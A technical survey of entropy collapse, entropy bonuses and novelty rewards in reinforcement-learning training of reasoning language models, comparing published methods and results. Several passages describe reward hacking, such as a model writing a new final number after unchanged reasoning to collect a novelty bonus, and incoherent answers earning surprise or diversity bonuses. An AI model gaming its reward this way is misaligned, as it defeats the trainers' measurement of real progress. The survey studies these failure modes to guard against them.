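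Petrenko and colleagues counted the clipped tokens and found that rounding caused more of them to hit the upper limit and fewer to hit the lower one, although the bias seems too small to cause a collapse by itself. When they kept the model's outputs in full precision and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, DAPO training of Qwen-3-8B went from entropy collapse to a rapid rise in entropy. They made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that some published cases of collapse were partly software artifacts.

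### Slowing the fall without paying for entropy

An entropy bonus rewards randomness directly without addressing the cause of its loss. Other remedies change how strongly particular tokens affect the update. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that target the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov randomly selects some of these tokens, equal to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance (the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model), which keeps their probabilities close to those under the policy that generated the answers. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as with GRPO.

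Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, rebalances all the tokens. It estimates the total entropy that a batch of updates would add, $U$, and the total it would remove, $D$, and then calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

The program multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1 + \lambda$ and the entropy-lowering ones by $1 - \lambda$. If the entropy-lowering total $D$ is 3 and the entropy-raising total $U$ is 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. In Xu and colleagues' own run, $\lambda$ averaged only 0.001, so the two totals differed by about 0.2%, although they describe the original flow as severely imbalanced. This is a second sign that the collapse comes from a small excess of entropy-lowering updates over entropy-raising ones.

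OPEFO averaged 52.4% accuracy on six mathematics tests. The fairest comparison is GRPO with one update per batch, which averaged 50.1%. The paper's ablation table makes the improvement look larger because it lists that baseline at 45.5%, the main table's score for GRPO with eight updates.

The published gains from these remedies don't agree well. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics tests, which differ between teams, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

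| Method | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| Upper limit of 0.28 | 38.8% | 47.2% | 49.8% | 44.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 43.5% |

Cui and colleagues found large gains with the bigger model, and Xu and colleagues found gains of four to five points. Jin and colleagues used the same model and training problems as Xu and colleagues but found no gain. One possible reason is that they tested the models differently. Jin and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 from every possible token, so a model with more entropy also made more random slips. Xu and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability. Cui and colleagues used a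 temperature of 0.6 on some tests and always took the most likely token on the others. Both choices remove much of the leftover randomness, so a model can benefit from exploring during training without making as many random slips in the test.

Jin and colleagues also tried randomly leaving a few rewarded tokens out of the update, a much cruder remedy. This scored 44.9%, about the same as Clip-Cov, so finding the right tokens may matter less than giving rewarded tokens less weight. Their own method adjusts that weight to keep entropy near 0.2 nats. It scored 45.7%, the highest of their entropy controls but less than one percentage point above GRPO.

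Chen, Shi and colleagues point out that DAPO's fixed limit also gives tokens that are already likely more room to grow. They instead raise the upper limit for unlikely tokens, lower it for likely ones and change the limits during training, for example to raise entropy in the first half and lower it in the second. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy could rise out of control when training Qwen-3-32B with DAPO. Their version moves the upper limit between 0.2 and 0.32, depending on whether entropy is below or above its starting value.

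### Is the collapse a harm or the cost of getting better?

If a question has one correct answer, training should remove the model's uncertainty about it. Petrenko and colleagues argue for preserving entropy, but they acknowledge that a policy with no randomness can earn the maximum reward and that sharpening an uncertain policy is a natural way to improve it. Their best scores on AppWorld, a test in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps, came from RLOO without explicit entropy control. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained using GRPO with one update per batch lost nearly all its entropy but still scored slightly higher than one trained with DAPO's limit. Cui and colleagues found no relation between the level of entropy their methods maintained and the model's performance.

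Final entropy is also a poor guide to accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained models only on mathematics and calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy on seven tests. The correlation was −0.89 for writing code, 0.63 for following instructions, and between −0.15 and 0.42 for the five mathematics tests. An earlier version of the paper (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a different correlation coefficient and reported −0.23 for AIME 2024, compared with 0.42 in the later version. Only the correlations for code and instructions were strong in both versions.

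Entropy tracks variety of wording. Across four training runs, its correlation was 0.88 with the share of distinct word sequences and 0.79 with diversity measured by Self-BLEU. Rephrasing the same solution can raise both measures, so these results don't show that a model with less entropy can solve a problem in fewer ways.

The clearest harm is to calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap, which made the model more confident in its mistakes and its confidence less useful for spotting them. Calibration worsened more in runs where entropy fell further. Poor calibration affects users even if the model is never trained again.

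Low entropy may also make the model harder to improve with further training. Chen, Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Shen that, without entropy control, the size of the training gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. As entropy approaches zero, updates must therefore shrink too, even when the model is confidently wrong.

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the opposite order, with three runs of each. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task much less well than those trained with methods that preserved entropy. The methods also differ in other ways, so entropy may not fully explain the difference.

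When entropy falls appears to matter more than how low it ends up. Within a task, runs with more total entropy over training tended to reach higher test accuracy, especially on AppWorld. The link was weaker in mathematics, which Petrenko and colleagues suspect is because Qwen-3's developers had already trained it heavily on such problems. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well.

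## What happens when a reasoning model is paid for randomness?

The most direct way to stop entropy from falling is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. Researchers borrowed the idea from games and robotics, where it is standard. With reasoning models, a small bonus often changes very little, but one a few times larger can turn the output into strings of unrelated tokens.

### Why the bonus works in games

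An agent in an Atari game has about ten actions, and a random one usually leads to another playable position. In *TRE* (2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues contrast this with text generation, where a language model picks from about 150,000 tokens and only a few make sense at any given point.

Suppose a model is certain of its next token. It can gain entropy by moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative:

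$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056 \text{ nats}$$

If the 1% is instead spread evenly over all the other tokens, the entropy rises by $0.01 \ln 149{,}999$, or about 0.119 nats, to a total of 0.175. Spreading the 1% over nonsense therefore gives about three times the bonus of putting it on one sensible second choice. In a game with nine other actions, spreading the 1% evenly would give 0.078 nats, only 1.4 times as much as putting it on a single alternative.

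The size of the vocabulary also makes the bonus hard to set. Suppose one token is worth a reward of 1 and all the others are worth 0. The policy that maximizes reward plus $\lambda$ times entropy gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. With $V$ tokens, the odds of picking a worthless one are

$$(V-1)\,e^{-1/\lambda}$$

The table shows the resulting chance of a worthless choice.

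| Bonus $\lambda$ | Ten actions | 150,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 0.07 | under 0.001% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 87% |

Doubling the bonus takes the language model from almost always right to usually wrong, while the game-playing agent hardly changes. The values of $\lambda$ apply only to this example, because real training weighs rewards and entropy differently. The right setting would also vary from token to token, since a wrong word matters more in some places than in others.

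Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, analyze the same problem through the gradient of entropy:

$$\nabla H = -\sum_a (1 + \log p_a)\,\nabla p_a$$

The factor $1 + \log p_a$ is large for rare tokens. Its size is 0.3 for a token with a probability of one half and 12.8 for a token with a probability of one in a million. At most $1/\delta$ tokens can have a probability of $\delta$ or more, so at least $V - 1/\delta$ tokens must be rarer than that. The sizes of their factors therefore add up to at least

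$$\Big(V - \frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\,|1 + \log \delta|$$

For a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, this is about 1.2 million. The bonus applies at every step, so the total also grows with the length of the answer. Real distributions are even more lopsided than the bound requires. In Qwen2.5-7B, an average of fewer than five tokens had a probability above one in a million.

This result shows where most of the available entropy is, but not that training must move probability there. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the update also depends on how the model's raw scores determine the probabilities. The bonus's direct effect on a token's raw score is multiplied by the token's probability, which is close to zero for rare tokens. Experiments that remove the rare tokens from the bonus are better evidence.

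### How small errors add up

One wrong token in a derivation can ruin everything after it, whereas a player can often recover from a bad move in a game. If each token independently has a probability $\epsilon$ of being such an error, the chance that a chain of $T$ tokens contains no such error is $(1-\epsilon)^T$.

| Length of chain | $\epsilon$ = 0.01% | $\epsilon$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 99.7% | 97% |
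| 512 tokens | 95% | 60% |
| 8,000 tokens | 45% | 0.03% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Reasoning models do check and correct their work, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for small errors. They are more realistic once a model has completely lost track of its reasoning.

Huang and colleagues varied the maximum number of tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's answers on two tasks. MATH is a set of competition problems, and in Countdown the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Without a bonus, accuracy rose as the limit increased, reaching 57.0% on MATH and 64.1% on Countdown.

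Bonuses of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy at the shortest token limits, 512 for MATH and 32 for Countdown. At limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus tested lowered accuracy on MATH. On Countdown, a bonus of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a 32-token limit and by 64.1 points with a 512-token limit. The latter drop was nearly all of the model's accuracy.

The results fit with errors accumulating over the length of an answer, but length can't be the whole explanation. With a limit of 512 tokens, a mild bonus helped on MATH, but even the mildest bonus no longer helped on Countdown. In the main experiments, a bonus of 0.001 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on MATH, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and by 0.9 points on Countdown. The bonus must therefore have added far less than a 0.1% chance of a ruinous error per token, since that rate would ruin 40% of otherwise correct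 512-token answers.

### From no effect to gibberish

In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a fivefold increase in the entropy bonus took it from having almost no effect to ruining the model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a bonus of 0.001, entropy still collapsed early, and average accuracy on five tests was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% without a bonus. With a bonus of 0.005, entropy had exploded by step 40.

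Before training, when the model was given a competition problem, a few sensible openings held nearly all the probability for its first token. In the exploded model, the probabilities were almost even across the vocabulary, and many of the highest-ranked tokens made no sense in that position. Its answers were largely meaningless sequences of tokens rather than incorrect arguments, because sampling evenly from the vocabulary mixes word fragments, symbols and pieces of code.

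The original model's entropy was high mainly at the few words that steer its reasoning, whereas the exploded model's entropy was high almost everywhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest a chain reaction in which one strange token makes the next harder to predict. Hu and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a bonus of 0.05 drove entropy to its upper limit. For a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, that limit is 11.9 nats, compared with the 0.37 nats that Jin and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training.

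Training doesn't correct a model that has stopped solving problems, because when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero and only the entropy bonus still changes the model. A KL penalty would pull the model back toward readable text, but many reasoning recipes, including the one Jiang and colleagues used, omit it.

The same thing happened to a search agent that Verma (2026) describes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book organized around failed training runs. The agent was a version of Qwen3-4B that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Without entropy control, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. A fixed entropy bonus then raised entropy too far and produced what the book calls "incoherent noise". With a smaller bonus, accuracy peaked temporarily, and entropy still exploded, but more slowly.

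Verma concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting because the pressure on entropy changes during training. Two runs can't establish that, and the book doesn't give the size of either bonus, but the explanation is plausible given how sharply the outcome changes with $\lambda$. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit only delayed the agent's collapse. Clip-Cov, which leaves a few high-covariance tokens out of the update, kept entropy between 0.73 and 0.64 nats. That range is several times the first run's starting level, so stable entropy here doesn't imply that the model stayed close to the original.

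It is hard to tell whether the steadier entropy improved the agent's answers. Its best score on the trivia test TriviaQA was 66.7%, but that came from about 36 questions. Two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

### Cases where the bonus helped

An entropy bonus doesn't always fail on text, even when entropy rises sharply. *Reasoning with Exploration* compares Qwen2.5-7B trained with plain GRPO and with an added entropy bonus. The bonus made entropy spike, but the model trained with it scored 16.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 11.9% for plain GRPO. Its average over four mathematics tests was 34.3%, compared with 33.4% without the bonus. It scored lower on two of the four, so the overall gain could easily be noise.

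With a 7-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues also found that a bonus of 0.001 raised scores by only 0.1 points on MATH and 0.2 on Countdown. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, which also shows that the problem can be controlled. Together, these experiments suggest that a well-chosen bonus is mostly harmless and rarely very useful, and that choosing badly does a lot of harm.

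### Paying only for plausible tokens

The first repair is to stop rewarding the model for giving probability to nonsense tokens. Huang and colleagues' method takes only the most likely tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates entropy from those. One version always uses the top two tokens, while the other uses the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. If one token already holds 99%, the second version gives no bonus at that step.

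The method also multiplies the bonus by $\log V / \log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the set, so the maximum bonus is the same as for the full vocabulary. With two tokens the multiplier is about 17, so the method gives a much larger bonus than an ordinary one would for the same uncertainty between two good words.

The 99% version raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.4% to 75.3% on Countdown and from 73.5% to 74.3% on MATH. Widening the set to 99.9% of the probability lowered the smaller model's Countdown accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%, which is some evidence that rare tokens cause the damage. The two-token version was less stable. It rewards uncertainty even where only one token is right, and on Countdown the average probability of the top token fell to about 0.67 partway through training.

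A third task used a reward model's score for general helpfulness. The smaller model averaged 3.24 without a bonus and 3.88 with the 99% version. The same reward model supplied both the training reward and the test score, which weakens the evidence for what looks like the method's greatest success. The reward model's scores on its own training data ranged from −3.5 to 4.0 with an average near zero, so an average of 3.88 is suspiciously close to the top. Huang and colleagues say that they did not investigate reward hacking.

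Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the rare tokens' role. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with three versions of the objective. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.9% without a bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the full vocabulary, and 58.1% with a bonus over only the likely tokens. Excluding rare tokens from the bonus prevented the loss in accuracy but barely improved on training without a bonus.

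The exam has only 30 problems, so the loss of 4.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems. The paper reports each score as an average over eight attempts per problem, or 240 attempts in total, but the two scores with a bonus can't result from averaging 240 attempts. Both are possible with 32 attempts per problem, so the scores may not be fully comparable.

### Aiming for a level of entropy

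Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, also uses only the likely tokens, and it applies the bonus only at the positions where the model is most uncertain. They found that even with both restrictions and a bonus of just 0.0001, entropy rose too far and average accuracy fell to 30.6%.

A likely reason is that the set of plausible tokens isn't fixed. As a model becomes less certain, it takes more tokens to reach a given share of the probability. The bonus then rewards those tokens as well, which makes the model even less certain. The training recipe also used DAPO's higher clipping limit, which raises entropy by itself. Huang and colleagues used the ordinary limit, which may be why they needed no further control.

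SIREN solves the problem by replacing the bonus with a target. It measures the average entropy $\bar H$ at the selected positions and compares it with the value $H_a$ at the start of training. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,(\bar H - H_a)^2$$

An ordinary bonus always rewards more entropy, but this term penalizes entropy above or below the target, so it can stop an explosion as well as a collapse. With a coefficient of 0.005, the setting at which the ordinary bonus had made entropy explode, entropy stayed high early in training and then declined gradually.

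SIREN's average accuracy was 46.1%, about two points above training without a bonus. Under majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, it scored 54.6%, compared with 48.7% without a bonus. With the target but neither restriction, the majority-vote score was 52.3%, so the target accounted for more than half of that gain. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same five tests on which they reported results.

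Another approach is to adjust the size of the bonus during training. Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER) sets a target based on the model's initial entropy and strengthens or weakens the bonus to approach it. It also accounts for the difficulty of each problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *PAEC* that this still doesn't determine which parts of an answer should receive the bonus.

Their method scores each position by how undecided the model is, and gives extra weight to a close contest between the two leading tokens. If those tokens have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the measure of competition simplifies to

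$$\frac{2p_2}{p_1 + p_2}$$

A 60/40 split scores 0.8, while a 99/1 split scores 0.02. The method gives an entropy bonus mainly at the high-scoring positions. It adds a penalty when average entropy there falls below a fraction of its initial value, but has no mechanism to lower entropy if it rises too high.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and selected checkpoints on a separate exam, a cleaner procedure than SIREN's. Under majority voting, PAEC averaged 41.6% on five mathematics tests, compared with 38.7% for AER and 35.5% for GRPO. But on a typical attempt, PAEC scored 32.7% and AER 32.4%. Choosing the positions carefully made little difference to individual answers, though it may have made the model's correct answers agree more often.

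With majority voting, removing either the choice of positions or the lower limit lowered PAEC's average score by about three points. Three of the five tests have only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on any of them raises the average by 0.7 points, and the differences amount to a handful of problems.

### Learning more from uncertain choices

*Reasoning with Exploration* takes a different approach and never pays the model to be uncertain. Instead, it changes how much the model learns from each token. The program calculates the entropy $H_t$ at the position of each token and adds part of it to that token's advantage:

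$$A_t' = A_t + \min\Big(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big)$$

With GRPO, $\alpha$ was 0.4 and $\kappa$ was 2. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. Its tokens have an advantage of 1.73, and the tokens of the wrong answers have −0.58. At a position with an entropy of 1.39 nats, the correct answer's advantage rises to 2.29, and a wrong answer's penalty shrinks to −0.29. At a position with almost no entropy, both barely change. The limit in the second term keeps a penalty from becoming a reward.

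The update treats the entropy $H_t$ as a constant, so the model has no direct incentive to become less certain. The added term tends to lower entropy, because it reinforces successful choices at positions where the model is uncertain. Entropy settled at 0.17 nats, slightly below its level in the same training without the term. Answers became longer but not more repetitive.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised accuracy on a typical attempt at AIME 2025 from 10.7% to 11.8%. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 256 answers was correct rose from 46.7% to 56.7%. Before training, the model scored 66.7% on that measure, so the method recovered only half of the drop caused by GRPO. When Jiang and colleagues tested the same idea on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model scored 43.5%, slightly below the 44.2% it scored when trained without it.

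### Putting the randomness in the prompt

Hu and colleagues argue that a reasoning model should vary between solutions and stay confident within each one. For half of the 16 answers in each group, they add a line to the prompt that names a "random seed" from 1 to 10. The number has no meaning of its own, but the model can learn to associate different approaches with different numbers. If $\tau$ is the whole answer, $s$ is the prompt and $z$ is the number, the objective adds a small multiple of

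$$\alpha H(\tau \mid s) - H(\tau \mid s, z)$$

The first term rewards variety when the model has no number, and the second rewards predictability once it has one. If $\alpha$ were 1 and the first term averaged over all the numbers, the expression would equal the mutual information between the number and the answer, which measures how much one reveals about the other. But $\alpha$ = 1 destabilized training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped to 52.5%. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 57.9% for GRPO.

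Answers had embeddings farther apart when their prompts contained different numbers than when they contained the same number, so the model responded to the number. Whether this response produced the gain is less clear. Adding numbers without the entropy terms lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 45.0% to 42.2%. The researchers didn't test the entropy terms with the same number in every prompt, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much the number itself contributed.

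The method also barely helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.4% accuracy, compared with 41.2% under GRPO. On one exam, the method produced more varied answers with this model than any other method did, but not the most accurate ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that variety helps only when a model can already produce valid solutions.

The table compares accuracy on a typical attempt in the studies that tested both an ordinary bonus and a repair. The models and tests differ between rows.

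| Study | Repair | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MATH | Likely tokens only | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, Countdown | Likely tokens only | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | Likely tokens only | 57.9% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Numbers in the prompt | 57.9% | 53.2% | 62.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Target level and selected positions | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
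| *Reasoning with Exploration* | Entropy added to the advantage | 33.4% | 34.3% | 35.2% |

Most of the repairs raise scores by one to three points over using no bonus. Their main benefit is protection against a badly chosen setting, since in most of these studies the ordinary bonus already did about as well as no bonus.

### High entropy without new ideas

A model can have high entropy and still repeat the same ideas. Chen and colleagues, who developed the determinant reward, object that an entropy bonus works on individual tokens, whereas people usually care about differences in meaning.

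Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, observed something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base without an entropy bonus, using DAPO, whose higher clipping limit is supposed to prevent collapse. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high, while accuracy stopped improving after about step 100. Early in training, the words at uncertain positions included "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a second thought. By step 80, they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let", which means the model was increasingly choosing at random among ways to begin a routine step.

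Most of the rise in entropy came from the penalties for wrong answers. Lowering DAPO's upper limit from 0.28 to 0.26 improved accuracy on AIME 2024 by only about one point, and lowering it further reduced accuracy. Wu and colleagues instead changed the baseline GRPO uses to compute advantages. With their setting of 0.4, training penalizes only the wrong answers if more than 60% of the answers to a problem are correct, and otherwise rewards only the correct ones. About 80% of answers then have no effect on the update.

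They prove that on hard problems this rule gives the smallest first-order increase in entropy of any baseline between 0 and 1, and they call the rule "explosion-proof". The smallest increase could still be too large, so the proof doesn't rule out an entropy explosion. In practice, entropy stayed steady. Accuracy on a single attempt improved across several models, but the chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts stayed about the same, so the models became more reliable without clearly solving a wider range of problems.

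## Do novelty bonuses lead reasoning models to new solutions?

Several teams have adapted the curiosity bonuses of game-playing agents for reasoning models, because more randomness at each token doesn't necessarily lead a model to new ideas. These bonuses reward rare final answers, unusual hidden representations or improbable text. Researchers mostly judge the results by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

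### What pass@k can and can't detect

If a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56%, because the model now almost never finds its already rare solution to the second problem.

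Pass@k is a better test of useful variety than the distance between texts, because paraphrases, translations and gibberish can all increase distance without helping a model solve more problems. But pass@k doesn't count a second method for a problem the model already solves, and it usually gives full credit for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

Counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is right also rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. If a model can narrow the possibilities to 50 equally likely numbers, 256 guesses will almost always include the right one. Fifty is realistic, because *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per mathematics question on average, even when sampled many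 times. Formal proofs avoid the problem because a program such as Lean checks every step.

### The challenge from base models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the best-known use of pass@k, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the base models caught up at large k and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce every line of reasoning the trained model used.

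The same thing happens with formal proofs, so guessing can't fully explain this result. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in Lean. Training substantially raised the model's success rate with 1 to 16 attempts per theorem, but lowered it with several hundred.

Song and colleagues found that, over many passes through the data, a model trained with GRPO solved fewer of its training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had never solved. Those questions give GRPO no direct training signal, so the narrowing must have spread from the solved ones.

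### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues' remedy is a novelty reward based on final answers. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

An answer earns the full bonus the first time it appears, half the fourth time and a tenth the hundredth time. The program multiplies the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and adds it to the advantage.

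The bonus doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a page of gibberish gets the same bonus as a careful argument if both end in the same new number. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, which stays clearly negative after a bonus of 0.1 is added. But if all eight are wrong, most of the training signal comes from the bonus.

Two features limit the damage. Repeating a wrong answer soon earns very little, and the update skips the final answer's tokens. Without the second feature, the model could earn the bonus by learning to write a different number after the same reasoning, which Song and colleagues call "bonus hacking".

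The plain count-based bonus helped models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. Researchers originally designed such bonuses for noisy rewards, where trying the same answer again gives more information. In mathematics, one check is enough to show that an answer is wrong, and Song and colleagues suspect that returning to known wrong answers harms generalization.

They therefore tried subtracting a baseline from the bonus, either the average bonus of the other answers in the group or a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer loses reward once it has appeared more than four times. On their easier training set the constant was 1, so the adjusted bonus could never be positive and only penalized repetition.

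Another variant penalizes an answer for each copy of it in the current group, without considering history. Replacing this penalty with a bonus for answers unique within the group produced no meaningful improvement.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B after 700 training steps on 3,840 problems of medium difficulty. Each score is an average over four mathematics tests and three runs.

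| Training | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Plain count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus group average | 22.1% | 37.2% | 40.7% | 60.3% |
| Count bonus minus constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for copies in the group | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

Much of the improvement in Llama's pass@32 came from a slower decline during training. Plain GRPO reached 47.4% at its best checkpoint, higher than any bonus method at its own best. Stopping GRPO there would have helped pass@32 more than any of the bonuses did. The gains in pass@1 depended less on the choice of checkpoint, with the constant baseline ahead of GRPO at both the best and final checkpoints.

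Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that the base model had failed in all 512 attempts. The bonuses helped it solve more of them, but training on these questions didn't meaningfully improve test scores with any method. Some of the new successes may have been lucky guesses, which would explain why the model learned so little from them.

### Distance in the model's hidden representations

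Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare answers using hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They average these over an answer's tokens, subtract the group's mean and compress the result into a short vector $h_i$. The bonus is

$$b_i = h_i^\top\Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

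where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The bonus lies between 0 and 1 and is high when few other answers point in the same direction. Suppose seven answers have the same vector and one differs. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the odd one out earns 0.875 and each of the others 0.018. Since the comparison starts afresh with each group, this is a diversity reward.

Gibberish could easily be the answer that differs most from the others. The program multiplies the bonus by only 0.01, so a wrong answer earns far less than the reward of 1 for a correct one. But when all eight answers are wrong, GRPO's rescaling magnifies this small bonus, and the most unusual answer gains as much as a lone correct answer would. Tuyls and colleagues found that the bonus hurt performance in such groups, so they removed it there.

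The researchers also tested the bonus without any training, using it to pick a few answers from a large pool for checking. This generally found a correct answer with fewer checks than random selection. The advantage disappeared when they generated the pool at temperature 1.5, probably because incoherent answers looked novel. The weakest models gained nothing from the bonus or did worse with it.

The training experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three mathematics tests. GRPO alone gave a higher pass@k than the base model at small k but a lower one at large k. Adding the bonus raised pass@k at large k to the base model's level or above, but lowered it slightly at small k. On AIME 2024, 80 attempts with the bonus did as well as 256 with GRPO alone. This is the strongest result for any of these bonuses at large k, although the researchers used the same 30 AIME problems to choose checkpoints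 and to report scores. The bonus also made each training step take about 1.37 times as long.

Tuyls and colleagues also report that the model's answers became less probable under the base model, which they take as a sign that it moved beyond its existing behavior. Strange wording would also make answers less probable, so the pass@k results are better evidence of new solutions.

### Surprise and disagreement

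Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration), first tried to count how often a model produced similar reasoning by converting its hidden states into short codes and counting those. Most answers fell into the same or neighboring codes. Tuyls and colleagues may have had more success with hidden states because subtracting the group's mean removes much of what all answers to a question have in common.

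Dai and colleagues then turned to surprise, the average negative log-probability that the model gives its own $T$ tokens:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $o_t$ is a token of the answer. This bonus is larger when the model samples an improbable token, whereas an entropy bonus is the same whichever token it samples.

They warn that an unlimited bonus would invite reward hacking, so they cap it at a fraction of the ordinary reward $r$:

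$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big)$$

They set $\kappa$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 1, and they reduce the weight $\omega$ during training. The table compares four answers with the typical token probabilities shown, assuming that correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn −1, and $\omega$ is 1.

| Answer | Token probability | Surprise | Reward without cap | Reward with cap |
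|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary wording | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct, unusual wording | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, ordinary wording | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, incoherent | 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.61 | −0.67 |

Without the cap, the incoherent wrong answer earns more than three times as much as the ordinary correct one. The cap ensures that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Even so, a correct answer can still earn more through odd wording, and the incoherent answer is penalized less than the ordinary wrong one. GRPO would therefore reinforce the incoherent answer if a group contained only wrong answers, which is the case that Tuyls and colleagues excluded. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, their cap would be 0 and they would get no bonus.

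Dai and colleagues' second bonus uses value estimates, which are predictions of the reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. Several predictors, called heads, share one network, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions:

$$B_{\text{critic}} = \text{std}\big(\hat V_1, \ldots, \hat V_K\big)$$

Unfamiliar gibberish could earn a bonus by making the heads disagree. The bonus should shrink once all the heads learn that gibberish leads to wrong answers, and a similar cap prevents the bonus from turning a negative advantage positive. Average disagreement did fall steadily during training.

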